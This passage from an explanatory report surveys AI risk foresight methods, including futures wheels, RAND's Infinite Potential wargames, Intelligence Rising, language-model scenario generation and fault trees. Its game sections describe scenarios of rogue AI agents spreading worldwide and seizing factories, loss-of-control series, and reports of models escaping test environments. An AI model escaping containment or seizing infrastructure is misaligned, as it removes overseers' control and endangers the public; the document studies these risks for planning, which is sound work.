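If every 100 wrong answers led to 90 more, the total would approach 1,000, and if they led to 100 or more, it would keep growing until something else stopped it. The wheel looks the same in all of these cases, and people are poor at judging the difference by intuition. Fröhling and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which participants working with simulated systems persistently misjudged feedback, accumulation and changes out of proportion to their causes. Glenn suggests using the wheel as a first step towards a formal model of the system, and for a loop such a model is surely necessary.

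The number of branches can also become a problem. If a group writes six first-round consequences, then three more for each entry in the next two rounds, it has 6 + 18 + 54 = 78 entries. Discussing each for two minutes takes more than two and a half hours, and a fourth round would add another 162 entries. Glenn warns that a wheel can become too complex before anyone sees a pattern in it. A HAZOP grows more slowly, but twelve functions and seven guide words still make 84 combinations, and the team must look for causes and consequences of each.

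So the team has to cut branches, but cutting the unlikely ones first would also remove rare catastrophes. It might be better to continue a branch only if it leads to someone new being hurt or requires a different safeguard. The office would then keep the branches for the new claimants and the charities, but would not need separate ones for people who file on day 40 and on day 45.

Competition is harder to map because the other side reacts. Suppose a swindler hears about the wrong deadline and advertises a paid service that rescues late claims. A team could easily add this to its wheel. But suppose the office then texts claimants a warning, and the swindler copies the message and changes the telephone number. To continue, the team would have to revise its branches after every move, and the same people would be choosing both the office's moves and the swindler's.

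The Belfer Center's subject has this difficulty on a larger scale. If developers protect the models they control, attackers have more reason to use downloadable ones, which Casper says are only about six months behind. Companies also respond to each other, and if one delays a release to add safeguards, a rival may release first. A pre-mortem can list these reactions as causes of failure, but no participant is assigned to play the attacker or the rival and try to win.

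## Role-play and tabletop games

In a tabletop game, different people make each side's decisions. If the welfare office held one, someone would play the swindler and try to beat the staff, so the staff could no longer choose his moves.

In a written scenario, one author sets the pace and decides what every character wants. Players in a game have to make decisions quickly, before they know enough, and alongside people who have other goals. Their decisions therefore add steps to the risk pathway that a single author tends to leave out, such as an official waiting two days for a lawyer, or two departments each believing the other has warned the public.

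Armed forces have long used role-playing games to train officers, and researchers were already using them to simulate nuclear catastrophes in the 1960s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sizes of game. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt. A full-scale wargame lasts for days and can take a year to plan. A tabletop exercise falls between the two.

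### The parts of a game

Suppose the welfare office sets aside an afternoon for a role-play. The organiser writes a starting situation in which a charity has telephoned on Monday morning to say that the chatbot told three of its clients they had sixty days to renew. The players take the roles of the office director, the person who runs the front desk, the swindler, and the account manager at the company that supplies the model. Each has a card with a goal and a fact the others don't know. The account manager's card says that his company replaced the model last month and that he must not admit fault without asking a lawyer.

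The game proceeds in turns. Here each turn stands for one day, and the players have fifteen minutes to talk and decide what to do. Between turns the organiser gives them new information, often called an inject, such as a journalist asking on Tuesday how many claimants are affected. A referee, often also the facilitator, decides what each action achieves, using judgement, fixed rules or dice. If the director texts a warning to every claimant, the referee might rule that a third of the phone numbers are out of date.

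A notetaker records the players' decisions and anything they asked for but could not get. In the debrief, the players drop their roles and explain what they thought was going on. The player who was the director might say she spent Tuesday looking for an employee she thought had deleted the chatbot's instructions, because nobody had told her about the new model. The fishbone diagram already listed the developer's silence about updates as a cause. The game shows that this silence could also send the office looking in the wrong place while more claimants get the wrong date.

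### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, runs a series of AI games called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. In many games, they act as the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their office but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

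Each game has two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss objectives and options. The situation usually gets worse in the second turn. Afterwards the players reconsider their first response, and in some games they also work out what could have prevented the crisis. The designers write the scenario in advance, so the referee has little to do, and the players' advice in the first turn doesn't seem to change what they learn in the second.

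In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In all four games, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would have made the cooperation needed in the other two cases very difficult.

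These choices imply a risk pathway that Smith and colleagues do not spell out. AI agents attack, the US government blames China and mobilises, and the two governments that most need to cooperate prepare to fight each other. A resulting war could kill far more people than the original attack. A team tracing the attack's technical effects might miss this pathway, because it depends on a mistaken belief about who attacked.

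The players also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They repeatedly found that they lacked the means to do what they wanted. The government had no good way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and no detailed plan for trying. It also could not quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, partly because most people with the skill work for private companies.

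#### The larger series

RAND has since published findings from larger groups of games.

| Series | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
| Economic | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |
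| European | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or with European scenarios |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |

The figures in the second column shouldn't be added up, because some games may be counted in more than one series. RAND's loss-of-control and economic series both include games with the Business and Civil Society scenario, and their dates overlap. The loss-of-control series must include at least four games that the economic series doesn't, one for each of its other scenarios, so the two series together contain between 30 and 52 separate games. The 17 games that RAND reports for Europe may also overlap with the loss-of-control series, which has a European Energy scenario. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" of simulations across the whole programme.

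The economic games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also noticed that if output grows while employment falls, the government collects less income tax just as more people need its money.

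The report recommends measures that are currently missing, including real-time monitoring of the labour market, emergency spending that legislators authorise in advance, and officials who can evaluate advanced AI without relying on the developers' own reports. Governments also need plans for dealing with a dominant AI company, ranging from routine information sharing to emergency intervention. Players found no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly could mean losing economic ground.

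Delay and confusion are most prominent in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. In its scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide in time whether they were dealing with a protest, a foreign influence campaign or an attack. State and local officials might face such a crisis first, without clear communication from the federal government or much understanding of the systems under attack.

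RAND also reports that players found that hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. That audience existed only in the scenario, and the players were former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. The games are therefore decent evidence that such a group gets stuck on attribution, but they provide hardly any about how the public would react to propaganda.

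### Intelligence Rising

Players' choices have more effect in Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to develop very advanced AI. It began as free role-play, and its designers turned it into a structured game in 2019. Players typically form four teams: the American and Chinese governments, and a large technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

Each turn stands for about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research capacity. It commits to these without knowing what the other teams chose, and can keep its choices secret afterwards. Research moves a team along a "technology tree", a chart showing which earlier advances each new one requires. Teams also have a budget and scores for soft, military and cyber power. The facilitator uses these scores, judgement and dice to decide what happens.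 The technology at the top of the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that deploys it has to roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Companies usually raced each other, and they told governments that safety mattered while neglecting it in private. Theft of research was among the most common events. Teams rarely signed treaties to slow down, and the treaties they did sign were often broken. Games went better when states coordinated early or paused development before the most advanced AI existed.

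The paper usefully lists the rules connected with each pattern. Several of the patterns look less surprising beside them.

| Frequent pattern | Relevant rule |
|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
| Teams steal each other's research | Every team has a cyber power score and can act in secret |
| American policy lacks continuity | The American government faces an election every two turns, which dice help decide |
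| China nationalises companies more easily | The referee makes an American attempt pass extra checks |
| Somebody breaks a treaty | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to defect |

The designers may well have been right to include these rules, but the evidence for the pattern is their reasons for doing so, and playing the game 43 times adds little further evidence.

Other results are harder to attribute to the rules. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, though many players were already worried about AI before the game. Still, the victory conditions may have encouraged teams to go ahead, and a bad roll would do the players no real harm.

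The team in second place also attacked the leader in quite a few games, because it expected to lose its independence once the leader deployed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say strong safety work often made no difference for this reason. The games left them much more worried about war, and they now consider it critical to have agreements that guarantee each side's autonomy. A company that tested only whether its own system was safe would miss this danger.

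They also report that in the games, China tended to act more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risk. But 35 of the 43 games took place in Europe, the US or Singapore, and the other eight were online. The facilitators observed that many players were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders than Western ones. The finding probably reflects how Western AI specialists imagine the Chinese government would act.

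### AI companies' own exercises

Developers have published much less about their games. The main public account is an October 2026 Axios story, which Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints. According to Axios, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" but said the company does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

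The imagined crisis might begin with a criminal misusing an available model or a swarm of agents escaping an internal test. The second has a precedent, since Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions that OpenAI's models had already escaped test environments. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. They know the technology, but the exercises themselves provide no evidence for their forecast.

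By this account, the planning focuses on the political aftermath, mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies expect no regulation to pass now, but NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that they want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. A company can rehearse this thoroughly without learning anything about preventing the disaster. Axios did not report the rules, number of players or results, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exercise has exposed a new danger or changed a company's published safety framework.

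### How far to trust a game

Rich Girven of RAND describes the Infinite Potential games as a way to bring structured feedback into a field that is still largely speculative. The feedback comes from other players and from the designers who wrote the crisis, so if the designers misunderstand how an AI agent spreads through a network, every group that plays will prepare for the wrong threat.

The designers also choose which crisis to play. Smith and colleagues say they leaned towards loss of control because the risk might be so large, though they admit it is unclear how it would happen. As with a pre-mortem, playing the four resulting games can't make the event more credible. RAND reasonably wanted to find out what officials would need, and for that purpose the crisis only has to be possible.

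Organisers select the few people who play. The four Robot Insurgency games had 50 places, of which current or former government officials filled 17 and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. In one game, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. A junior analyst playing the Secretary of the Treasury may reason well, but has never had to defend a decision to a president. Intelligence Rising drew many players from groups already interested in AI risk, and five of its games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in catastrophic risks.

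Records of the games can also be thin. The Intelligence Rising paper is based on the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge all of this. RAND uses dedicated notetakers and a standard template, which is better. But for the economic series, an internal AI tool summarised the notes before people reviewed the result, so an unusual remark by one player could have been lost.

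These games mostly produce lists of things people would want in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists better biological surveillance and early warning. Such a list can direct further work, but a player's wish for a shutdown switch isn't evidence that the switch would work. The Robot Insurgency players doubted that a switch would be feasible across so many products and worried about civil rights. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review, which gives readers more to check the players' ideas against.

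New risk pathways are rarer. The best candidates are the mistaken mobilisation against China and the attack by the side that is losing the race. In both, the harm comes from people's reactions to the AI or to each other. Neither would greatly surprise a historian, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that specialists in international relations would expect many of the patterns they found. An assessor can still add these pathways to a list of risks, provided the entry is labelled as coming from a game and gives no probability based on how often players reached that outcome.

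To find out whether a pattern comes from the players or the rules, designers could change one rule and play again. For example, they could remove the elections from Intelligence Rising and see whether American policy becomes steadier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to build and run their own games, so that people can compare the results. Both tests need many players. Running two versions ten times each, with 12 people per game, would take 240 people, and the experts whose judgement matters most are usually the hardest to recruit.

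## Language models as generators of scenarios

The experts a game needs are hard to recruit, but a language model is always available. Given a short description of an AI product, it can list dozens of possible consequences in minutes. Researchers have used models to look for harms that a team might miss, and to write stories about how a proposed law might change those harms. In this work the model comes up with the harms and people mostly check them, whereas in the healthcare study people read a model's stories and then thought of harms themselves.

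### The steps of a pipeline

A generation pipeline is a fixed series of steps, each using the output of the one before. A welfare office could examine its chatbot with these six steps.

1. The team describes the use in a few sentences, including who relies on the chatbot and what happens to someone who follows its advice.
2. It lists the people affected and the ways the chatbot could fail. A model can suggest both, and the team corrects the suggestions. The people might be claimants, landlords, front-desk staff and charities. The failures might be a wrong deadline, a refusal to answer, and an answer the claimant can't understand.
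3. It asks the model what each failure would lead to for each group. Four groups and three failures make 12 prompts, and the team may run each several times because a model's answers vary.
4. It has the model sort the consequences into harms, benefits and unclear cases. "Fewer claimants telephone the office" could be any of the three.
5. It removes duplicates, such as "claimants fall behind on rent" and "tenants build up arrears".
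6. People judge what is left. They reject the implausible entries, rate the others and add what the model missed.

A computer can do most of the first five steps quickly, but the sixth takes people's time, and the value of the exercise depends on how well they do it.

### AHA! and Farsight

An early tool of this kind, *AHA!*, combined a language model with paid online workers. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) started from an ethical matrix, a table that other researchers had first developed for thinking about biotechnology in food production. It has a row for each group affected and a column for each way the system could go wrong. The researchers wrote the rows by hand for software that screens job applicants, including the applicant, future applicants, the hiring manager and the applicant's family. They gave this example to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to generate rows for other products,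 and then refined the results.

For each cell of the table, the tool writes a vignette, a short unfinished story. In one, the software has wrongly rejected the reader's application, and the reader has to say what harm follows. Workers and GPT-3 completed the same vignettes. In early trials, workers seemed to engage more deeply when the vignette addressed them as "you". The trials also showed that vignettes had to state how people would use the system's output, because otherwise workers and GPT-3 described misuse of the system instead of the resulting harm. The researchers therefore specified that software for detecting toxic language in employees' emails would notify the employee's manager.

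They tried the tool on hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring of staff messages, and disease diagnosis. GPT-3 and 98 workers described 4,113 possible harms. Each source produced a similar number of unique harms, but the types differed significantly, so the two together gave more variety than either alone. Different errors also led to different types of harm, which is a good reason to ask about wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately.

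Nine professionals in responsible AI reviewed the results in interviews and found affected groups and harms they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether teams should start with the tool or use it only to check their own lists. They also noted that the tool may replace the problem of thinking of harms with the demanding task of reviewing them. The 4,113 harms average more than 800 per product, so a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need almost 14 hours per product.

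Farsight (2024), by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, is for people who are still building a prototype. Fröhling and colleagues describe it as a way to bring foresight into prototyping and make practitioners more aware of possible harms. This is a sensible stage for it because the design is still easy to change. They add that generative tools of this type often cover a single application and favour immediate harms over those that spread through society. In their own study, they tried to find these wider harms.

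### Simulated futures wheels

Fröhling and colleagues had a language model answer the questions of a futures wheel. They chose four AI products, ranging from one already in wide use to one that exists only as an idea:

- a chatbot companion for lonely people
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- a "death app" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying

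Each wheel had six simulated participants, or agents. Each agent was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, prompted to take one attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90 per cent of the final consequences were risks. Each agent worked through three rounds, starting with immediate consequences and ending with effects on society. Its prompts included its own earlier answers but not the other agents'. The model then sorted the final consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and a second model removed duplicates.

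Three of the researchers labelled 75 consequences by hand, and the model correctly classified all 25 that they considered risks. But this only tests whether the model can identify harmful consequences, and it could pass even if those consequences would never happen.

The researchers ran the wheel 30 times for each product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Sorting reduced these to 32 risks for the toy and 58 for the griefbot, and removing duplicates left 27 and 47. When the researchers combined the runs, few new risks appeared after about the twentieth run. This plateau marks the limit of what one model produces from one set of prompts, so the combined list could still be missing important risks.

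Even the figures of 27 and 47 are generous, because the prompt told the second model to remove only items with exactly the same meaning. The published list of 21 risks for the chatbot companion includes three that most reviewers would surely count as one: a widespread decline in mental health that burdens healthcare systems, a global rise in mental health emergencies that burdens healthcare systems, and a deterioration in physical and mental health that increases healthcare burdens.

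### How people's risks compared

The 42 experts and 42 laypeople who drew wheels for comparison each worked alone on one product. The experts included teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot. Eighteen people in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. Another 290 experts then rated the resulting risks without knowing who or what had produced them; 170 rated risks from the agents and 120 rated risks from people.

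Six experts working without AI produced 7 to 17 unique risks per product, and six laypeople produced 14 to 20. With AI suggestions available, experts produced at least 23 per product, while laypeople's totals hardly changed.

| | Agents' risks | People's risks |
|---|---|---|
| Judged systemic | 93% overall | 12% to 63%, with one exception |
| Likelihood (out of 5) | 3.57 to 3.84 | Higher |
| Severity (out of 5) | 3.51 to 3.70 | Higher |
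| Novelty (out of 5) | 2.64 to 2.99 | Mostly 2.3 or lower |

The exception was the death app, where raters judged every risk from the unassisted experts to be systemic. The published figures for the other groups are inconsistent. The paper's introduction gives the low of 24 per cent, for people who could use AI suggestions. In the results section, the share for the same people is between 43 and 63 per cent, and the lowest share is 12 per cent, for experts who worked on the griefbot without AI. In both sets of figures, the share of risks judged systemic was usually much lower for people than for the agents.

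The agents' prompt for the last round asked for "systemic" consequences and defined the word, in terms adapted from guidance on the EU AI Act, as including significant effects on international markets or society as a whole. The raters also used a definition based on the Act, so the agents' risks, with phrases such as "widespread social unrest", may have scored well partly because they repeated the language of that definition. To qualify, raters also had to judge a sample risk to be systemic, which would tend to select people who apply the label freely.

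Raters considered the risks people proposed both more likely and more severe than the agents' risks, so the agents' greater reach did not make their risks seem more serious. Because different people rated the two sets, small differences in the ratings may not mean much.

Seven specialists, whom the researchers call domain leaders, looked more closely at the three less mature products. They judged about 75 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic, compared with 93 per cent for the larger group. They rejected some risks, such as data breaches, because they apply to any AI product, and others because they were too vague or too personal. One doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion". The specialists also said that reacting to a list was easier than starting with a blank page, and one found risks he or she had never considered in that way.

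The leaders then added 19 risks. One concerned what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether a school or the police would hear of it. This is more useful to a toy company than most of the agents' list because the company can prepare for it by deciding in advance what the toy should say and whom it should alert. A warning that "critical thinking skills decline systemically among youth" doesn't give the company anything as specific to do.

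### Rewriting stories under a proposed law

A model can also write the same story twice, once without a new law and once with it in force, so that readers can say which version seems worse. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos did this in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers and users of certain AI systems to disclose the use of AI, for instance by labelling some generated content.

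The researchers first gave GPT-4 ten broad themes concerning generative AI and the news, but its stories repeated the same few harms. Nine out of ten stories about well-being involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. The researchers therefore switched to 50 specific types of impact, taken from an earlier study of stories written by people. GPT-4 wrote three stories for each type, set in the United States in 2029, and then rewrote them after receiving the text of Article 50.

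Two of the researchers checked whether each story showed the intended impact. They dropped 11 of the 50 types of impact, including discrimination, which they suspect the model's content safeguards had blocked. When they asked for physical harm, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia instead. Dropping the 11 types left 117 pairs of stories. Each of 234 raters read three pairs, so every pair had six raters.

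Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 before the law and 0.38 lower after it, though the size of the drop varied by theme.

| Theme | Fall in severity |
|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 0.89 |
| Autonomy | 0.72 |
| Labour | 0.63 |
| Politics | 0.56 |
| Well-being | 0.44 |
| Trust | 0.36 |
| Media quality | 0.34 |
| Education, security and social cohesion | No significant change |

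Barnett and colleagues had people rate stories in which GPT-4 had already decided what the law would do. They conclude from the ratings that people perceive the law as effective against some harms and largely ineffective against others, but the ratings don't directly measure views of the law. In one story, an invented scandal drives a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag and all its readers pay attention to the fact-checkers, so the outcome is clearly less severe. In reality, whoever spreads such an article might remove the tag, or readers might ignore it.

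The researchers propose the method as a cheap first step before pilots or experiments, and say legal and policy experts should check whether the effects are plausible. This use is reasonable because a lawmaker who reads the rewritten story can at least see that the law depends on readers noticing the tag, and can test that assumption with real readers.

#### Testing many policies at once

The larger study, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), compared thousands of combinations of policies. It concentrated on political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. Members of the public had suggested policies against each, such as "News publishers should fact check all stories". The 31 policies for political manipulation alone can be combined in 2³¹, or more than two billion, ways.

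The researchers scored a combination with this formula:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the fall in harm between the original stories and versions rewritten with the measures in force. It combines severity (weighted 0.65) and the number of people affected (weighted 0.35). C is the total cost of the measures, which the researchers estimated themselves in place of a panel of experts. D is the average support for the measures among members of the public. The researchers put the three quantities on a common scale and chose their weights, α, β and γ.

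They searched the combinations with a genetic algorithm, a program that starts with random combinations, mixes parts of the best ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats the process. It finds good combinations but not necessarily the best one. Human raters could not have kept up, so OpenAI's language model o3-mini rated the stories.

| What counts | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity |
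|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and public support | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Going from three measures to 11 lowers severity by less than a tenth of a point. Perhaps a few well-chosen measures account for nearly all of the reduction, or perhaps the model writes a happier ending whenever its prompt mentions a new law, however many measures the law contains. Anyone using the method could test the second explanation by adding a measure that should have no effect, such as a rule about the typeface of news headlines, and seeing whether severity still falls.

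There is some evidence for the second explanation. When cost was not a factor, the program could choose measures that the researchers had marked as legally or technically impossible, and it chose at least one in 67 per cent of runs. One such measure would have made it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts. The model evidently readily wrote stories in which impossible laws succeeded.

In a test on only 18 stories, the model's ratings for the three harms followed people's average ratings fairly closely. The correlations were 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. Individual raters in the earlier study had agreed very little, with a reliability score of 0.07, so the model reproduces an average that few people may share. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived rather than actual reductions in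 harm, and that officials should treat the results as a starting point. A single run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180, which is cheap compared with a trial of a real policy.

### Whether a longer list contains more real risks

The main argument for using language models to generate scenarios is that they produce a broader list of risks. None of these studies compared its list with later events, so they can't show how many of the risks were real.

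The number of risks a model lists does not show whether the list is useful. Suppose the welfare team lists 12 risks, of which 8 are real, and a model lists 47, of which 12 are real. The model has found four more real risks, but the team must also reject 35 false ones. That work is clearly worthwhile if one of the extra four would have caused hundreds of claimants to lose their homes. If instead the model's only real risks were the same 8 the team already had, the team would have wasted its time reviewing the list.

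Fröhling and colleagues answer that models should suggest a wide range of risks and experts should judge them. A false entry does little damage if someone removes it. This is a fair defence of using models for a first draft, but the study's prompts made false entries harder to remove. The researchers told the agents to state each consequence "as a present certainty, not as a future possibility", so a far-fetched risk reads just like a likely one. They also warn that people may mistake polished output for a validated assessment.

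A model also tends to repeat what others have published. Fröhling and colleagues concede that a model's risks rearrange what people have already anticipated and are not truly unknown, although they claim earlier that their agents can find risks nobody has categorised before. Their ratings fit the concession better, since no product's risks averaged as high as 3 out of 5 when raters considered whether a risk was new to them.

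Repetition is less of a problem than it sounds, because few teams know the published literature. A benefits office that has never read about people trusting chatbots too much will gain from an old warning. The more serious problem is that a model may keep leaving out the same harms. Environmental harm was almost absent from the wheels whether the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 or the stronger GPT-5, although GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences. Both specialists who reviewed the toy raised electronic waste. A team that knows about an omission can correct it by asking for environmental harms directly, as Barnett and colleagues did with their 50 types of impact, but then people have done part of the imagining.

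Local knowledge is harder to supply. A model has no information that the welfare office stopped posting reminders, or that claimants keep screenshots of their chats, unless someone includes it in the prompt. Fröhling and colleagues suggest giving the model relevant documents, or having people write the first ideas for the agents to extend. Both would help with facts that somebody has recorded or thinks to mention. They also suggest simulating people with different experiences, such as a carer or a member of a marginalised community. This is riskier. Barnett and colleagues cite research that models represent particular groups less well than averages, and can produce caricatures. A simulated claimant might complain convincingly about deadlines but never mention keeping screenshots.

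### The work left to people

Reviewing a long list of scenarios is tedious, and the people best able to do it are usually busy. A second model could save them hours by grouping similar entries and putting the most serious first. But it may rank a local and unusual risk near the bottom for the same reason that the first model nearly missed it. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the low-ranked entries. If they find several good ones, they can't rely on the ranking.

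People may also get worse at foresight if they stop practising it. Fröhling and colleagues cite earlier work which found that relying on AI for ideas can reduce exploratory thinking and erode skills. Their own study didn't follow participants over time, so it can't show whether this happened. They report that specialists value the discussion itself, because it brings out assumptions and makes people feel responsible for the decisions that follow. A welfare team that merely approves a model's list would miss that discussion, and might know less about its own chatbot than a team that had argued over a shorter list.

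Whether the tool only supports people's judgement, as the usual reply claims, depends on the order in which they work. People who see the model's 47 risks first may find it hard to think of another, while those who start alone can still compare their list with the model's afterwards. The office could give its staff half an hour to write their own risks before anyone opens the model's list, and record which list each risk came from. After a few sessions, it would know whether the model was still adding risks the staff had missed, and whether the staff's own lists were getting shorter.

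## Turning a story into a causal pathway and a risk register entry

By now the welfare office could have stories, a mock letter, a futures wheel, notes from a game and a language model's list of harms. A manager can't do much with these, because to prevent a harm she needs to know which events lead to it and where somebody could stop it.

Touzet and colleagues' requirements for a risk scenario are a good test of whether a story contains enough detail. In the story behind the futures wheel, the developer replaced the chatbot's model and the old sixty-day deadline came back. Suppose the office has since resumed sending reminder letters and posts one on day twenty.

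| What a scenario needs | In this story |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A new model that follows the office's thirty-day instruction less reliably |
| Conditions that already hold | The developer has no duty to announce updates, and the renewal form states no deadline |
| Events in order | The chatbot tells a claimant she has sixty days; she relies on it; the letter does not correct her; she files on day forty-five; the office rejects her claim |
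| Safeguards that may hold or fail | The reminder letter and the right to appeal |
| Harm | She loses the payment and cannot pay her rent |

To fill in the table, the analyst has to explain why the letter didn't work, which a storyteller could skip. It may have gone to an old address, or she may not read English well. Or it may have said only "your renewal is due soon", which gives no reason to hurry to someone who expects to have sixty days. Each explanation needs a different remedy, so the analyst has to find out which is true. Suppose it is the last.

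### Event trees

An event tree starts from one event and branches each time something can go well or badly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Here is a tree for the model update.

```
The new model follows the thirty-day instruction less reliably
├── Chatbot still gives thirty days ........... files on time
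└── Chatbot gives sixty days
    ├── Claimant checks the date elsewhere .... files on time
    └── Claimant relies on the answer
        ├── Letter corrects her ............... files on time
        └── Letter does not correct her, and she files late
            ├── Appeal succeeds ............... payment arrives late
            └── Appeal fails .................. payment lost
```

Only two of the five endings hurt the claimant, but the tree shows that the office has no safeguard between the update and the first wrong answer. The first thing that could protect her is her own decision to check the date, and the office shouldn't count that as one of its safeguards. A test after each update would add a branch before any claimant is involved.

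Analysts can later give each step a probability, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes, but the tree is useful without any numbers. The tree suits a story with a clear beginning and safeguards that act one after another. Many branches of a futures wheel have this form.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the harm, called the top event, and works back to its causes. The causes meet at gates. An AND gate means all of them must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. The fishbone diagram also works backwards, but it can't show this difference.

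Let the top event, T, be "the office rejects a renewal claim as late". The team thinks of six basic causes:

- S: the mailroom stamps the form with the wrong date
- O: the claimant has an old leaflet that says sixty days
- U: the update makes the chatbot say sixty days
- N: nobody tests the chatbot after the update
- L: the letter gives no date
- F: the form gives no date

The tree then reads

T = S OR [(O OR (U AND N)) AND L AND F]

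The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the top event (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*). This tree has three: {S}, {O, L, F} and {U, N, L, F}.

A cut set with a single member is often a weak link, because one mistake is enough to cause the harm. Here that member is the mailroom's stamp, which has nothing to do with AI, so a team that began with the chatbot would probably have missed it. The other two sets share L and F. Printing the deadline on the form would therefore break both, while testing the chatbot would break only the last. The fishbone exercise had already suggested that printing the deadline might be the cheapest remedy, and the fault tree gives a reason to think it would also prevent more harm.

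The set {U, N, L, F} requires four things to go wrong together, but a single mistake can cause more than one of them. If the office produces its letter and its form from the same template, one clerk's omission accounts for both L and F, so the two safeguards protect people less than two separate ones would. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about shared causes with the example of identical valves, which a single manufacturing defect can disable all at once.

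Engineers often combine the two kinds of tree, using the event tree to lay out the sequence and a fault tree to show why a safeguard in it, such as the letter, might fail.

A fault tree contains only the causes that the analyst considered realistic, and each is either present or absent. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that partial failures are hard to model. A printed deadline counts as a complete fix in the formula above, although it won't help a claimant who cannot read it.

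Choosing top events is also harder for AI. According to the handbook, analysts covered the Minuteman missile with three fault trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. Nobody can write such a short list for a foundation model. Jackson and colleagues say more generally that these methods assume people can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is a poor assumption for language models in open-ended use. Fault trees work better for a story that ends in one definite harm, and the reasons people give in a pre-mortem are good material for building the tree.

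### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram puts one event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and protective controls go between the event and its consequences.

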